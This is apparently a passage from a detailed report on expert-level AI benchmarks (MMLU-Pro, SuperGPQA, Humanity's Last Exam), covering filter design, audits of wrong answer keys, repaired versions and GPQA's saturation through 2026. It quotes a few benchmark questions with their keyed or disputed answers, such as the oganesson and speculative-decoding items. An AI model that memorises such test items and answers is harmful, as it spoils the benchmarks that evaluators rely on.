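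To find the easy questions, the team ran eight small open models on MMLU and dropped every question that more than four answered correctly. That removed 5,886 of 13,937 questions, including 60% of the business questions but only 16% of the maths questions. They then added problems from a science and engineering website and from two existing collections of university-level problems, which brought the total to 12,032. GPT-4-Turbo expanded each question from four options to ten. Experts later deleted new options that were also correct, leaving an average of 9.47 options per question.

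When MMLU-Pro launched, GPT-4o had the highest score, 72.6%, compared with 88.7% on MMLU. GPT-4-Turbo scored 63.7% on MMLU-Pro and 86.5% on MMLU, so the gap between the two models grew from about two points to about nine.

Fewer lucky guesses explain only a small part of GPT-4o's 16-point drop. Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU and about 11% on MMLU-Pro. If GPT-4o knew 85% of MMLU's answers and guessed the rest, which fits its score there, the extra options would lower its score by only about two points. Removing the easy questions lowered the score more. If GPT-4o had answered all 5,886 of them correctly, its score on the remaining MMLU questions would have been about 80%. Fewer lucky guesses would have lowered that to about 77%. The other four points or so must come from the added problems and from new wrong options that the model chose, minus any gain from corrected answer keys.

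One physics question shows how an extra option can lead a model to a wrong answer. It asks for the focal length in water (refractive index 1.33) of a thin lens that has an index of 1.53 and a focal length of 10 inches in air. The bending power of the lens is proportional to the ratio of the two indices minus one, which is 0.53 in air and 0.150 in water, so the focal length in water is 10 × 0.53/0.150, or 35.2 inches. GPT-4o subtracted the indices instead of dividing them and got 26.5 inches. That was not an option, so it chose the nearest one, 25.2. With ten options, a wrong calculation is more likely to land near one of them, so the model has less indication that it made a mistake.

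Wang and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's score on MMLU-Pro rose 19 points, from 53.5%, when it wrote out its reasoning, but its MMLU score rose only 1.5 points. This is good evidence that MMLU-Pro depends more on reasoning than MMLU does. Changing the prompt's wording typically moved MMLU-Pro scores by about two points, less than half as much as on MMLU.

*Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) describes MMLU-Robust, which adds further plausible wrong options to MMLU-Pro to study how models behave as a task gets progressively harder. Going from four options to ten lowers the score expected from random guessing by 15 percentage points, but going from ten to twenty lowers it by only five.

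### SuperGPQA: more fields

The research group M-A-P released *SuperGPQA* in February 2025 with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Despite its name, it is not by David Rein's team. It has 26,529 questions in 285 graduate subfields, with at least 50 in each, while GPQA covers three sciences. The subfields include agriculture and service-related fields, which earlier tests had mostly ignored, as well as law, literature and military science, but science, engineering and medicine still supply 77% of the questions.

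The project divided the work between people and models:

- *Sources.* Experts, meaning people who had or were pursuing a PhD, collected problems from textbooks and other sources they trusted, and attached screenshots so that reviewers could check them.
- *Transcription.* Undergraduate and master's students from leading Chinese universities translated the problems into English and turned them into multiple-choice questions, usually with ten options. Models' answers helped them judge how hard each question was.
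- *Inspection.* Software caught formatting faults, and a group of strong models then answered the questions and flagged suspicious ones. Experts reworked those with full web access, spending more than 30 minutes on each by their own account. The team also trimmed questions that models found too easy.

The team settled on this division of work after early mistakes. At first it let students choose the sources, and experts judged the resulting questions too easy or unreliable. Some annotators, including experts, also trusted exercise websites, where many of the answers were wrong. GPT-4o, o1-mini and other models often gave the same wrong answers with the same faulty reasoning, which the team took as a sign that they had been trained on those websites. It therefore treated a question as highly suspicious when several strong models chose the same wrong option.

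DeepSeek-R1 had the best score at launch, 61.8%, followed by o1 with 60.2%. This small lead is meaningful because the set is large. The standard error on 26,529 questions is about 0.3 points, so by Wang's rule of thumb for comparing two models, the 1.6-point lead is about five standard errors. The same lead on the 198 Diamond questions would be noise. In a subfield with 50 questions, a score of 60% has a standard error of seven points, so the project's rankings of the top five models in each of the 285 subfields are mostly unreliable.

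Scores by discipline also show that a model with a higher GPQA score can do worse outside GPQA's three sciences. OpenAI's o3-mini, at high effort, scored 62% in science, against 41% for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, but 37% in history, against GPT-4o's 53%.

Many of the textbook references are translations from Chinese, and the team guesses that this partly explains the strong results of Chinese models. Published problems are also more likely than new ones to appear in training data, even if only in their original language.

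### Humanity's Last Exam: only questions that models fail

HLE's organisers, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, asked specialists for original questions and tested each one on models before anyone reviewed it. Nearly 1,000 contributors from 50 countries wrote the questions in the final set. The organisers offered a prize pool of $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

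| Stage | Questions | How they got there |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Over 70,000 | Contributors tried questions on the models |
| Submissions | About 13,000 | The models failed them |
| Candidates | About 6,000 | Experts reviewed and refined them |
| First public release, January 2025 | 3,000 | Organisers and expert reviewers approved them |
| Final public set, April 2025 | 2,500 | Organisers removed faulty and searchable questions |

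The model-failure filter tested each text question on six models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, o1-mini and o1-preview. Questions with an image went only to the first four, which can read images. A question that required an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, to allow for lucky guesses. If six models guess blindly among five options, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%, so without this allowance the filter would have rejected many good questions.

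*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) describes two rounds of expert review. In the first, reviewers with graduate degrees picked questions in their own fields and scored them from 0 (discard) to 5. Each question received one to three reviews, and contributors revised their questions in response. In the second, the organisers and the most thorough first-round reviewers chose the best questions. Reviewers were told that a question that stumps models isn't necessarily a good one, and that they should mark down questions that were hard only because they needed a calculator or a computer program, which the tested models couldn't use. A review was expected to take three to five minutes, and reviewers didn't have to verify a solution if that would take longer than five.

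Because the reviews were so short, the organisers opened a bug bounty programme after the release, inviting the public to report wrong answer keys and badly worded questions. They checked each report by hand and consulted the question's writer where appropriate. Specialists still disputed a sizeable share of the answers.

*Searchable questions.* The organisers also compared models with and without web search. If a model got a question right with search and wrong without it, a person checked the question and removed it if the answer was easy to find. This takes much less work than GPQA's method, in which three skilled people searched for the answer to every question, but it misses questions whose answers the search tools of early 2025 couldn't find. Phan and colleagues report that models' scores were similar before and after the removals. That is weak evidence that few questions were searchable,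 because the check flagged only questions that a model had already failed without search.

The organisers kept other questions private. A model that scores much higher on the public questions than on the private ones has probably learned from the public ones. After the release, contributors sent in thousands more questions, and the organisers built a second private set from them.

Mathematics makes up 41% of the public set, followed by biology and medicine (11%) and computer science (10%). The subjects also include chess and classical ballet. About 14% of the questions need an image as well as text. One question asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, and another asks for a translation of a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone.

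### Launch scores on HLE

| Model | Whole set | Text questions only | Used in the filter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 2.3% | Yes |
| Grok 2 | 3.0% | 3.2% | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 4.3% | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 4.6% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.6% | 6.6% | No |
| o1 | 8.0% | 7.8% | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 8.5% | No |
| o3-mini, high effort | – | 13.4% | No |

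After this filter, a model's score would be close to zero however much it knew, so these scores don't show how little the models knew. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* presents them as evidence of a marked gap between models and human experts, but it also says they are low "partially by design", and the table has no human score for comparison.

For example, suppose contributors write 1,000 questions. Model A always answers 900 of them correctly and has a 5% chance on each of the others. Model B always answers only 100 correctly and also has a 5% chance on each of the rest. If A is the filter, it removes those 900 questions and about five others that it happens to answer correctly, then scores about 5% on the remaining 95 when retested. If B is the filter, about 855 questions remain, and B also scores about 5% on them. A reliably answers nine times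 as many of the original questions as B, but each model gets about the same score on its own filtered set.

In general, if x is a model's chance of answering a particular question correctly on one attempt, its expected score on the questions it failed is

score = average of x(1 − x) / average of (1 − x)

with both averages taken over all the questions that contributors tried. A question the model always gets right (x = 1) adds nothing to either average, so the score doesn't depend on how many of those there were. A question it always gets wrong (x = 0) adds only to the bottom. Only questions that the model answers inconsistently can raise the score above zero. HLE's organisers give the same explanation for the scores not being exactly zero, and they warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

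HLE's actual filter was stricter than this, because most questions had to stump several models at once. The share of questions rejected gives a better idea of what the models could do. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 submissions, so roughly four in five attempts failed to stump the models. That rate isn't a proper score either, because contributors could rework a question and try again, but it is far higher than 2.7%.

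HLE's filter also distorts comparisons between models. It used o1 but not o3-mini, so it removed questions that o1 could answer and kept any that only o3-mini could. On HLE's text questions, o3-mini scored 13.4% and o1 scored 7.8%, though the two were nearly level on GPQA Diamond in OpenAI's own tests (77.2% and 75.7%) and on SuperGPQA's science questions (both about 62%). Some of o3-mini's lead may be real, because most of it comes from mathematics, where it scored 18.6% and o1 scored 7.4%.

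The filter also lowers the scores of models that weren't in it, because models trained in similar ways tend to fail on the same questions. Grok 2 was not in the filter and scored 3.0%, about the same as GPT-4o. The effect should be smaller for models that differ more from the six in the filter, as newer models generally do. Part of the later rise in HLE scores, which eventually passed 50%, therefore reflects the filter's weaker effect on newer models.

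HLE's launch results on overconfidence have the same problem. Evaluators asked each model for its confidence in each answer and compared that with its accuracy. GPT-4o's calibration error, a measure of the typical gap between the two, was 89 percentage points. But filtering for questions a model got wrong keeps its confident wrong answers and discards its confident right ones. Even a model whose 90% confidence is justified on ordinary questions would look badly overconfident on the questions it failed. The filter can't fully explain the overconfidence, because DeepSeek-R1, which was not used in it, had an error of 73 points.

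### How the designs compare

| | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public questions | 12,032 | 26,529 | 2,500 |
| Score from random guessing | About 11% | Just over 10% | At most about 5% |
| Best launch score | 72.6% | 61.8% | 13.4% (text only) |
| Grading | Match a letter | Match a letter | A model compares the answer with the key |
| Source of questions | Existing tests and a website | Mostly textbooks and websites | New questions from specialists |

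*Guessing.* All three sets make guessing less profitable than GPQA does, and HLE goes furthest because three quarters of its questions have no options.

A program can grade multiple-choice answers by comparing letters, but an exact answer in HLE may be a fraction where the key has a decimal, so HLE uses o3-mini as a judge. The judge is instructed to compare the final answer with the key and not to solve the problem itself. According to the reviewers' instructions, the automatic check during submission sometimes marked a right answer wrong, which could let a question that a model had solved into the set. In MMLU-Pro, if the grading program can't find a letter in the response, it picks an option at random, so an unreadable answer still earns about a tenth of a point on average.

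HLE's prize pool comes to $200 per question in the final set, the same as GPQA's estimated cost per question. HLE's figure leaves out reviewers' time and the cost of running the models. Prizes went to at most 550 questions, so most contributors worked for co-authorship or out of interest. MMLU-Pro saved money by reusing old questions, and SuperGPQA saved expert time by sending experts only suspicious questions. At GPQA's rate of $100 an hour, half an hour of expert time on every SuperGPQA question would have cost about $1.3 million.

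Larger sets also cost more to run. At ten cents a question, the cost of Gemini 4 Argon on Diamond, one pass would cost about $250 on HLE, $1,200 on MMLU-Pro and $2,700 on SuperGPQA. Actual costs depend on the length of the model's reasoning on each question.

Any filter that keeps questions because models fail them also tends to keep questions with wrong answer keys, since a model that answers such a question correctly gets marked wrong. MMLU-Pro's filter used weak models, and experts then checked the answers. They found 350 wrong keys among the MMLU questions, about 4% of those that had survived the filter. Experts later examined 120 of GPT-4o's failures and attributed 2% to wrong keys, which suggests that about 0.5% of the whole set has wrong keys, not counting any that GPT-4o happened to match.

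Adding options is risky because a model asked for a plausible wrong option may write a correct one. MMLU-Pro's experts found 1,953 such cases among the MMLU questions alone. If a reviewer misses one, the question has two right answers but only one earns the point. SuperGPQA's team had similar trouble with questions that ask which statement is correct, and had annotators rewrite them in a standard form.

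If six strong models all choose the same wrong option, HLE's filter passes the question to reviewers, who may spend five minutes on it. SuperGPQA treats that agreement as a sign that the question may be flawed and sends it to an expert for half an hour. Either response is reasonable, since the models may share a misconception or the answer key may be wrong. Determining which is true takes an expert's time, and HLE spent far less of it on each doubtful question.

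## July 2025 to late 2026: how many HLE answers are wrong

Four teams have checked answers in HLE's public set, and the share they found wrong or seriously disputed ranges from about 15% to 29%. That is several times the maximum error rate implied by the best models' scores on GPQA Diamond. HLE's specialists may have made no more mistakes than GPQA's did, because HLE accepted only questions that leading models got wrong, which made questions with incorrect official answers more likely to be included.

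### How a model-failure filter concentrates errors

Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions and give 50 of them a wrong answer. If the models solve 80% of the other 950, the filter rejects 760 of those and passes 190. It also passes all 50 questions with wrong answers, because a model that solves one correctly won't match the contributor's answer. The share of questions with wrong answers therefore rises from 5% before filtering to 21% after it (50 of 240).

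In general, if e is the share of submitted questions that are faulty and a is the share of the sound ones that models solve, then

faulty share after filtering = e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a))

| Sound questions that models solve | Faulty share if 2% were faulty at the start | Faulty share if 5% were |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 3.9% | 9.5% |
| 80% | 9.3% | 20.8% |
| 95% | 29.0% | 51.3% |

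The problem gets worse as models improve. If a team repeated HLE's procedure with models that solve 95% of sound submissions, more than half of its question set could be faulty unless contributors almost never made mistakes.

The bottom of the fraction is the share of all questions that pass the filter. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports that about 13,000 of HLE's 70,000 attempts passed, which is 19%. At that rate, the filter multiplied the contributors' error rate by about 5.4, turning 3% into 16% and 5% into 27%. The true multiplier was probably smaller, because some of the 70,000 attempts were reworked versions of the same question. A model can also make the same mistake as the writer and match the wrong key, which gets the question rejected. If one faulty question in five were rejected this way, the 21% in the example would fall to 17%.

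Expert review then cut the 13,000 questions to about 6,000 candidates. Such a cut lowers the share of faulty questions only if reviewers discard them more often than sound ones. In the example, 190 sound and 50 faulty questions reach the reviewers. If they keep half of the sound ones and a quarter of the faulty ones, 12% of what remains is faulty. To get back to the original 5%, they would have to keep sound questions five times as often as faulty ones. HLE's reviewers had only a few minutes per question, so they could more easily catch vague wording than a wrong number at the end of a derivation.

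### Chemistry and biology

FutureHouse, a non-profit lab that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published the first large audit in July 2025. It reported that peer-reviewed papers directly conflict with 29 ± 3.7% of the answers to HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), the lab checked 321 questions using independent specialists and Crow, its own literature agent. The checks found support for about half of the answers and classed another 20% as "nuanced", meaning the verdict depends on interpretation.

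The margin of 3.7 points is narrower than the 5.0 points that the usual formula gives for 321 randomly chosen questions. If the 321 are all of HLE's text-only questions in these subjects, as Ríos' wording implies, the margin doesn't need to account for random selection. The larger uncertainty is whether FutureHouse judged each answer correctly, which can't be estimated from the number of questions.

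One of FutureHouse's examples asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The keyed answer is oganesson, element 118, which physicists first made around that time. FutureHouse objected that people have made only five atoms of it, that theory predicts it is a solid, and that published figures for the Earth's noble gases leave it out. Without oganesson, the usual answer is radon. At almost any given moment there are no atoms of oganesson on Earth, so it could as easily count as absent as rarest. If the answer were radon, the question would probably have been too easy to pass HLE's filter. FutureHouse blamed the filter for many "gotcha" questions like this one, which it thought confused even their writers.

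An HLE answer that conflicts with a published paper may still be correct. Papers can be mistaken, and HLE deliberately accepted questions based on contributors' unpublished research, which no literature search could confirm. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* goes further than FutureHouse's criterion by describing the 29% as incorrect or misleading.

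Phan and colleagues made that point in a revised version of their paper, which also reported two general audits they had run, each on 300 questions. The first identified common kinds of imprecise question, such as those whose answer depends on rounding, and the organisers removed or revised similar ones. In the second, which used new questions, reviewers disagreed with 15.4% of the answers after the question writers had a chance to reply. The 95% range is about 11% to 19%, and the 15.4% rate is equivalent to 385 questions in the public set.

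The appendix describes these reviewers as experts from leading US research universities, but it also mentions recruiting students from top US universities to solve a sample of questions in full. If these are the same people, 15.4% could be too low, because a student may defer to a specialist who explains an answer confidently.

After FutureHouse's audit, the organisers also reviewed a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions and found disagreement on about 18%. They do not say how many questions they reviewed or how many reviewers checked each one, but they report that the rate would have been 25% if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to flag a question. That difference accounts for seven of the eleven percentage points between their 18% and FutureHouse's 29%, and the remaining four are about the size of FutureHouse's margin of error.

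Whether one reviewer's objection should be enough to reject an answer depends on who the reviewer is. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a source that the others didn't, such as a decades-old paper, and it confirmed the answer. If the lone dissenters were all wrong, they objected to 7 of the 82 sound questions, which is believable for specialists judging work outside their exact subfield. But the lone dissenter is sometimes the only reviewer who knows the topic. The question writers who replied also had a stake in the result, since an accepted question earned them co-authorship and sometimes a prize.

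Phan and colleagues add that some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option, and that reviewers needed to know this to judge those questions fairly. HLE's own rules called for unambiguous answers that specialists accept, so reviewers had reasonable grounds to object to such questions.

### All 2,500 questions

In February 2026, Zhai, Wang and colleagues published *HLE-Verified*, an audit of the whole public set. They work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, and some are on the Qwen team. They judged 668 questions sound as published, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

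Outside specialists, mostly with master's degrees or PhDs, first assessed the question, the answer and the worked solution separately. Several leading models then attempted each question eight times, and in-house specialists used the assessments and the models' attempts to decide whether it was sound. For repairable questions, two independent teams of specialists proposed corrections, models proposed others, and the in-house specialists chose or combined them. The team only repaired questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where others could reproduce the result.

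Only 27% of the questions passed unchanged, but not all of the other 73% have wrong answers. Some of the 1,143 repairs only fixed the worked solution, which evaluators don't use for grading. The uncertain group reflects the auditors' expertise as much as the questions themselves. Among the questions that didn't pass at once, Zhai and colleagues left about two thirds to three quarters of the answers undecided in physics, engineering and the humanities, but far fewer in mathematics and biology.

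Their test results show roughly how many repairs matter for scores. GPT-5.2 gained 38.04 points on the text-only questions whose wording or answer key they changed, and 9.95 points on all the text-only questions. Unchanged questions can't add to the gain, so the changed ones must make up 9.95/38.04, or 26%, of the total. The results for four other models also give 26%, which is about 560 questions, or roughly half the number of repairs.

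Not all of these 560 questions have wrong answer keys. In computer science, most wording faults were formatting errors that changed the question's meaning. When the team faulted the answer itself, the answer was usually incorrect, from about 70% of the time in chemistry to 97% in biology and medicine. The other faulted answers were incomplete, vague or badly formatted.

*A disputed repair.* One of the repaired questions concerns speculative decoding, a method for making a language model write faster. A small "draft" model proposes words, and the large "target" model accepts each one with probability

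min(1, P_target / P_draft)

where the two P's are the probabilities that the models assign to the word. The question asks what acceptance rate to expect when the same model plays both parts, as a sanity check. The two probabilities are then equal, their ratio is 1, and the target accepts every word. The original key said less than 1, because the draft and target steps use different routines on the graphics chip, and rounding makes their probabilities differ slightly. Zhai and colleagues changed the key to exactly 1 and called the original a confusion of hardware with theory.

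The new key, 1, is right about the algorithm, but the old key better predicts what an engineer would measure. Rounding differences that lower the ratio cause a few rejections, and those that raise it above 1 don't make up for them. People run sanity checks on real machines, so the writer may well have meant the measured result. A strong model would also be expected to give the textbook answer, so with a key of 1 the question would probably never have entered HLE. The repair therefore turned a trick question into an easy one. A specialist could reasonably have fixed the wording and kept the old key.

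### Physics

The physics figure comes from *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) by Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, most of them physicists at Durham University, who needed reliable answers for a different experiment. They started with HLE's 228 questions in physics and related fields and kept the 99 that had no image, required an exact answer and needed several steps of physical reasoning. They found that the published answer was incorrect or physically impossible for 16 of these. Will Yeadon, the lead author, is also listed as a contributor to HLE.

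Sixteen out of 99 is 16%, with a 95% range of about 10% to 25%. The team checked these questions more than a year after the organisers settled the public set, so the errors had remained after expert review, the organisers' audits and the public bug bounty.

The 16% covers only wrong answers. Of the 90 questions set aside for the main experiment, the team dropped another 11 because they were ill-posed, contradicted themselves or had more than one defensible answer. Three of these described invented physical laws too vaguely to determine a single answer. Another used Basquin's law, which relates the size of a repeated stress to the number of cycles a material survives before it breaks. A solver has to assume a maximum number of cycles, and the answer key assumes 10⁷, but 10⁶ is equally standard. If the allowable stress falls with the number of cycles to the power 0.1, a typical value for metals,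 the choice changes the stress by about 26% (10^0.1 is 1.26), so a model that chose 10⁶ would get no credit for a correct solution.

The team corrected the answer keys of 14 of the 79 questions it kept. Counting the 11 it dropped, 25 of the 90 questions (28%) had a serious fault.

### Why the rates differ

| Team | Questions | Who judged | What counted as a fault | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | 321, chemistry and biology | Its literature agent and outside specialists | Papers directly conflict with the answer | 29% |
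| Phan and colleagues | 300, whole set | University reviewers, with replies from authors | Disagreement remains after the reply | 15.4% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health subset | Several reviewers, with replies from authors | The same | About 18% |
| Phan and colleagues | The same subset | The same | One reviewer dissents | 25% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All text-only questions | Specialists, helped by models | The team changed the wording or the key | About 26% |
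| Yeadon and colleagues | 99, multi-step physics | Mostly physicists | The answer is incorrect or impossible | 16% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | 90 of the same questions | The same | Wrong answer, or no single answer | 28% |

The rates depend more on the criterion than on the subject. When auditors count only answers that remain wrong after discussion, they get 15% to 18%. When they count any question with a substantial objection to its wording or answer, they get 25% to 29%. Some of the agreement within each range is due to chance, since the samples are small and cover different subjects, and Zhai and colleagues' 26% leaves out the questions they couldn't settle.

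The Alibaba team judged 38% of the answers invalid among the biology and medicine questions that didn't pass at once. If about 73% of biology and medicine questions fell into that group, as in HLE as a whole, then about 28% of all answers in those subjects were invalid, close to the 29% FutureHouse found on similar material. This comparison is rough, and the two audits aren't fully independent, because both used models and the Alibaba team knew of FutureHouse's result. A stronger test would be to check whether the two teams flagged mostly the same questions. If they did, the faults are probably real; otherwise, much of each list may be auditor error.

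For a model with perfect knowledge that never matched a faulty key, these rates put HLE's ceiling somewhere between 71% and 85%.

### What the repairs do to scores

Zhai and colleagues ran the models on the text-only questions five times each, before and after the repairs, and averaged the results.

| Model | HLE | HLE-Verified | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
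| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The team puts the gain at 7 to 10 points on the whole set and 30 to 40 on the changed questions, though DeepSeek V3.2 gained 11.5 on the whole set. The repairs narrowed the gaps between the models but didn't change their order. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 15.5 points to 11.8.

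The table probably contains at least one error. Qwen3-Max-Thinking's scores before the repairs are identical to Claude Opus 4.5's in both columns, and the paper's text reports a gain of 8.92 points for Qwen, while the table implies 8.2. The difference is too small to affect the overall results.

After the repairs, models did better on the changed questions than on the rest. If the changed questions are 26% of the total, GPT-5.2 scored 52.5% on them and about 40% on the others. For Grok 4.1 Fast the figures are 43% and 24%. HLE's filter would produce this pattern, because a question with a correct key got into the set only if models found it hard, while an easy question could get in if its key was wrong. Once the key is corrected, models get the easy question right. Two other explanations also fit. The unchanged questions include the ones that Zhai and colleagues couldn't settle, and wrong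 keys among those would lower scores. The auditors may also have moved some keys toward the answers that models give, as in the speculative decoding question.

The repairs also reduced the models' measured overconfidence. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 points to 28, because the model had often been confident in an answer that the auditors later accepted. On the whole text-only set, the error fell only from 45 to 36, so wrong answer keys explain less than half of the overconfidence measured on HLE.

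### Whether model-assisted audits favour those models

An audit that uses a model to choose which questions to check can favour that model, even if every correction is right. Suppose 100 questions have wrong answer keys, and models A and B each answer 50 of them correctly, with 25 in common. An auditor examines only the questions where A's answer differs from the key and is well argued, and corrects the keys for the 50 that A got right. A gains 50 points and B gains 25, because the other 25 questions that B got right still have wrong keys.

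Zhai and colleagues had some protection against this. Specialists screened every question, whatever the models answered, and the team didn't treat agreement among models as proof that an answer key was right. But they write that repeated failure by several strong models could trigger another expert check, so wrong keys that models happened to match probably got less attention.

In the second stage, a model also read the question, the published answer and earlier models' responses, then drafted a corrected answer for the specialists to consider. Specialists who read a fluent solution before working out the problem themselves may accept it too easily.

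The scores show no sign that the repairs favored particular models. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, Alibaba's own model, had a middling gain. DeepSeek V3.2 gained the most, although it reads only text and the team used models that can also read images to check answers in the first stage. This comparison can't detect a bias toward models in general, because models often give the same answer, and changing the key to match it would raise all their scores. As with GPQA, testing for that bias would require new specialists to answer a sample of the repaired questions without seeing either key or any model's response.

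Three of the four auditing teams have a stake in the results. FutureHouse builds the kind of agent it used as a judge, and Alibaba competes with the developers of most of the models it tested. Scale AI helped organise HLE, so its reputation is tied to a low error rate. Yeadon and colleagues don't sell a model, though they used models to help label the solutions in their experiment.

### The repaired versions

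FutureHouse released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of chemistry and biology questions that its specialists and its own tools had validated. Dropping doubtful questions is safer than repairing them, because nobody has to decide what the right answer is, but it changes what the set measures. A literature agent can confirm only answers that published papers contain, so the set leans toward questions that a good search can answer, which HLE's organisers had tried to exclude. It probably suits literature agents, including FutureHouse's, better than the original did. If FutureHouse kept only the half of the answers that it found support for, the set has about 160 questions, and a score of 50% has a standard error of four percentage points.

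Zhai and colleagues published all 2,500 questions in *HLE-Verified*, with labels that record which parts they changed and why. They also note what kind of specialist could settle each of the 689 uncertain questions. Evaluators can therefore leave out the uncertain questions, or use only the 668 that passed unchanged, whose answer keys don't depend on the team's repairs.

HLE's organisers responded to the criticism by announcing HLE-Rolling, a version that they would update regularly with corrections and new questions, and Phan and colleagues later launched it. They intend researchers to move to it as models approach the highest achievable score on the original set. A score on HLE-Rolling means little without a date or version number, and evaluators have to rerun older models after every update to compare them fairly with newer ones.

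Artificial Analysis uses HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions, in its index of model performance. A score of 50% on it has a standard error of 1.6 points, compared with one point on the full set. By Zhai and colleagues' labels, somewhat more than 1,100 HLE questions needed no change to their wording or answer key, so a clean set of 1,000 is possible but would use most of them. How clean a subset is depends on how its questions are chosen. Choosing questions on which independent specialists agree, as GPQA Diamond does, removes doubtful keys. Choosing questions that strong models can solve would do so too, but it would also raise scores.

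Scores on these versions aren't comparable. DeepSeek V3.2's 36.4% on HLE-Verified is higher than GPT-5.2's 33.4% on the original HLE, but GPT-5.2 scores well above DeepSeek V3.2 on both sets.

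## November 2025 to late 2026: GPQA saturates and HLE scores pass half

By February 2026, the best models had little room left to improve on GPQA Diamond. The highest achievable score on HLE is lower because more of its answer keys are wrong, but models started so far below it that they still had some room to improve after their scores rose from 8% to more than 50%.

### GPQA Diamond after GPT-5

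Grok 4 held the record in Vals AI's tests when GPT-5 came out in August 2025. The table continues that series. Vals AI uses two prompts for each question and scores every model out of 396 answers.

| Came out | Model | Score | Wrong answers | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 88.1% | 47 | $15 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 85.6% | 57 | $10 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 91.7% | 33 | $12 |
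| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 91.7% | 33 | $14 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.5% | 18 | $12 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 27 | $30 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 93.2% | 27 | $50 |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.2% | 19 | $20 |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 91.7% | 33 | $1.20 |

Wrong answers fell from 47 to 18 in the seven months between Grok 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none of the models that Vals AI tested over the next six months beat Gemini 3.1 Pro. In Artificial Analysis' tests, GPT-6 Astra led in October with 96.3% at its "xhigh" effort setting and 96.1% at "max", so more thinking no longer raised its score measurably.

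The gaps between the top scores in Vals AI's table are within the noise. Gemini 3.1 Pro is one answer ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and 15 answers, or 3.8 points, ahead of GPT-5.6 Luna. The larger gap is about two standard errors by Wang's rule of thumb, which would be borderline evidence of a real difference between two models chosen in advance. But Gemini 3.1 Pro is the best of 26 models that scored above 90%, and the top score in a large group is usually partly due to luck.

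Five successive Claude Opus models, from 4.5 to 5, scored 85.9%, 89.6%, 90.2%, 92.4% and 93.4%. No single step is large enough to be evidence of improvement by itself, but if all five models were equally good, the chance of their scores rising in exact order of release would be 1 in 120.

Cheap models now score close to the leaders. GPT-5.6 Luna matches the score of Gemini 3 Pro, the record holder in November 2025, at a tenth of the output price. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same family, answered 14 more questions correctly than Luna but costs about 17 times as much. GLM 5.3 Flash, which costs 25 cents per million output tokens, scored 86.4%, slightly above GPT-5, which costs $10. Qwen 3.8 27B, which has 27 billion parameters, scored 88.9%, one point above Grok 4.

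### When evaluators retired the sets

In its May 5, 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI wrote that GPQA had shown "remarkable staying power" but was "clearly saturated", as were many other classic reasoning tests in science, mathematics and coding.

Vals AI probably stopped testing new models on GPQA in the first days of September. Its archive notice has no date, but its last results include Claude Fable 5.1 and not GPT-6 Astra, which Artificial Analysis was already ranking on September 4.

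Artificial Analysis' decisions are easier to date because each came with a numbered version of its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several tests.

| Version | Date | Change to expert question sets | Weight on private questions or answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January 2026 | Drops MMLU-Pro | – |
| 4.2 | September 4, 2026 | Drops GPQA Diamond | 40% |
| 4.3 | September 7, 2026 | Keeps the original HLE, at 10% | 45% |
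| 5.0 | October 28, 2026 | Replaces the original HLE with HLE-Diamond, at 10% | 60% |

VentureBeat reported the first of these changes, which also removed a mathematics competition and a set of coding problems. Artificial Analysis (2026) called GPQA Diamond "an exceptional scientific reasoning evaluation that has now been saturated" when it dropped the set. The original HLE was still in versions 4.3 and 4.3.2 of the index. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* describes version 4.3.2, which was current on October 22, so the original HLE left the index with version 5.0, six days later.

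Artificial Analysis now lists GPQA Diamond, the original HLE and MMLU-Pro as "legacy" evaluations in its methodology. Its catalogue, *AI Model Evaluations*, gives that label to HLE and MMLU-Pro but not to GPQA Diamond. GPQA's removal from the index is therefore a more reliable way to date its retirement than the label.

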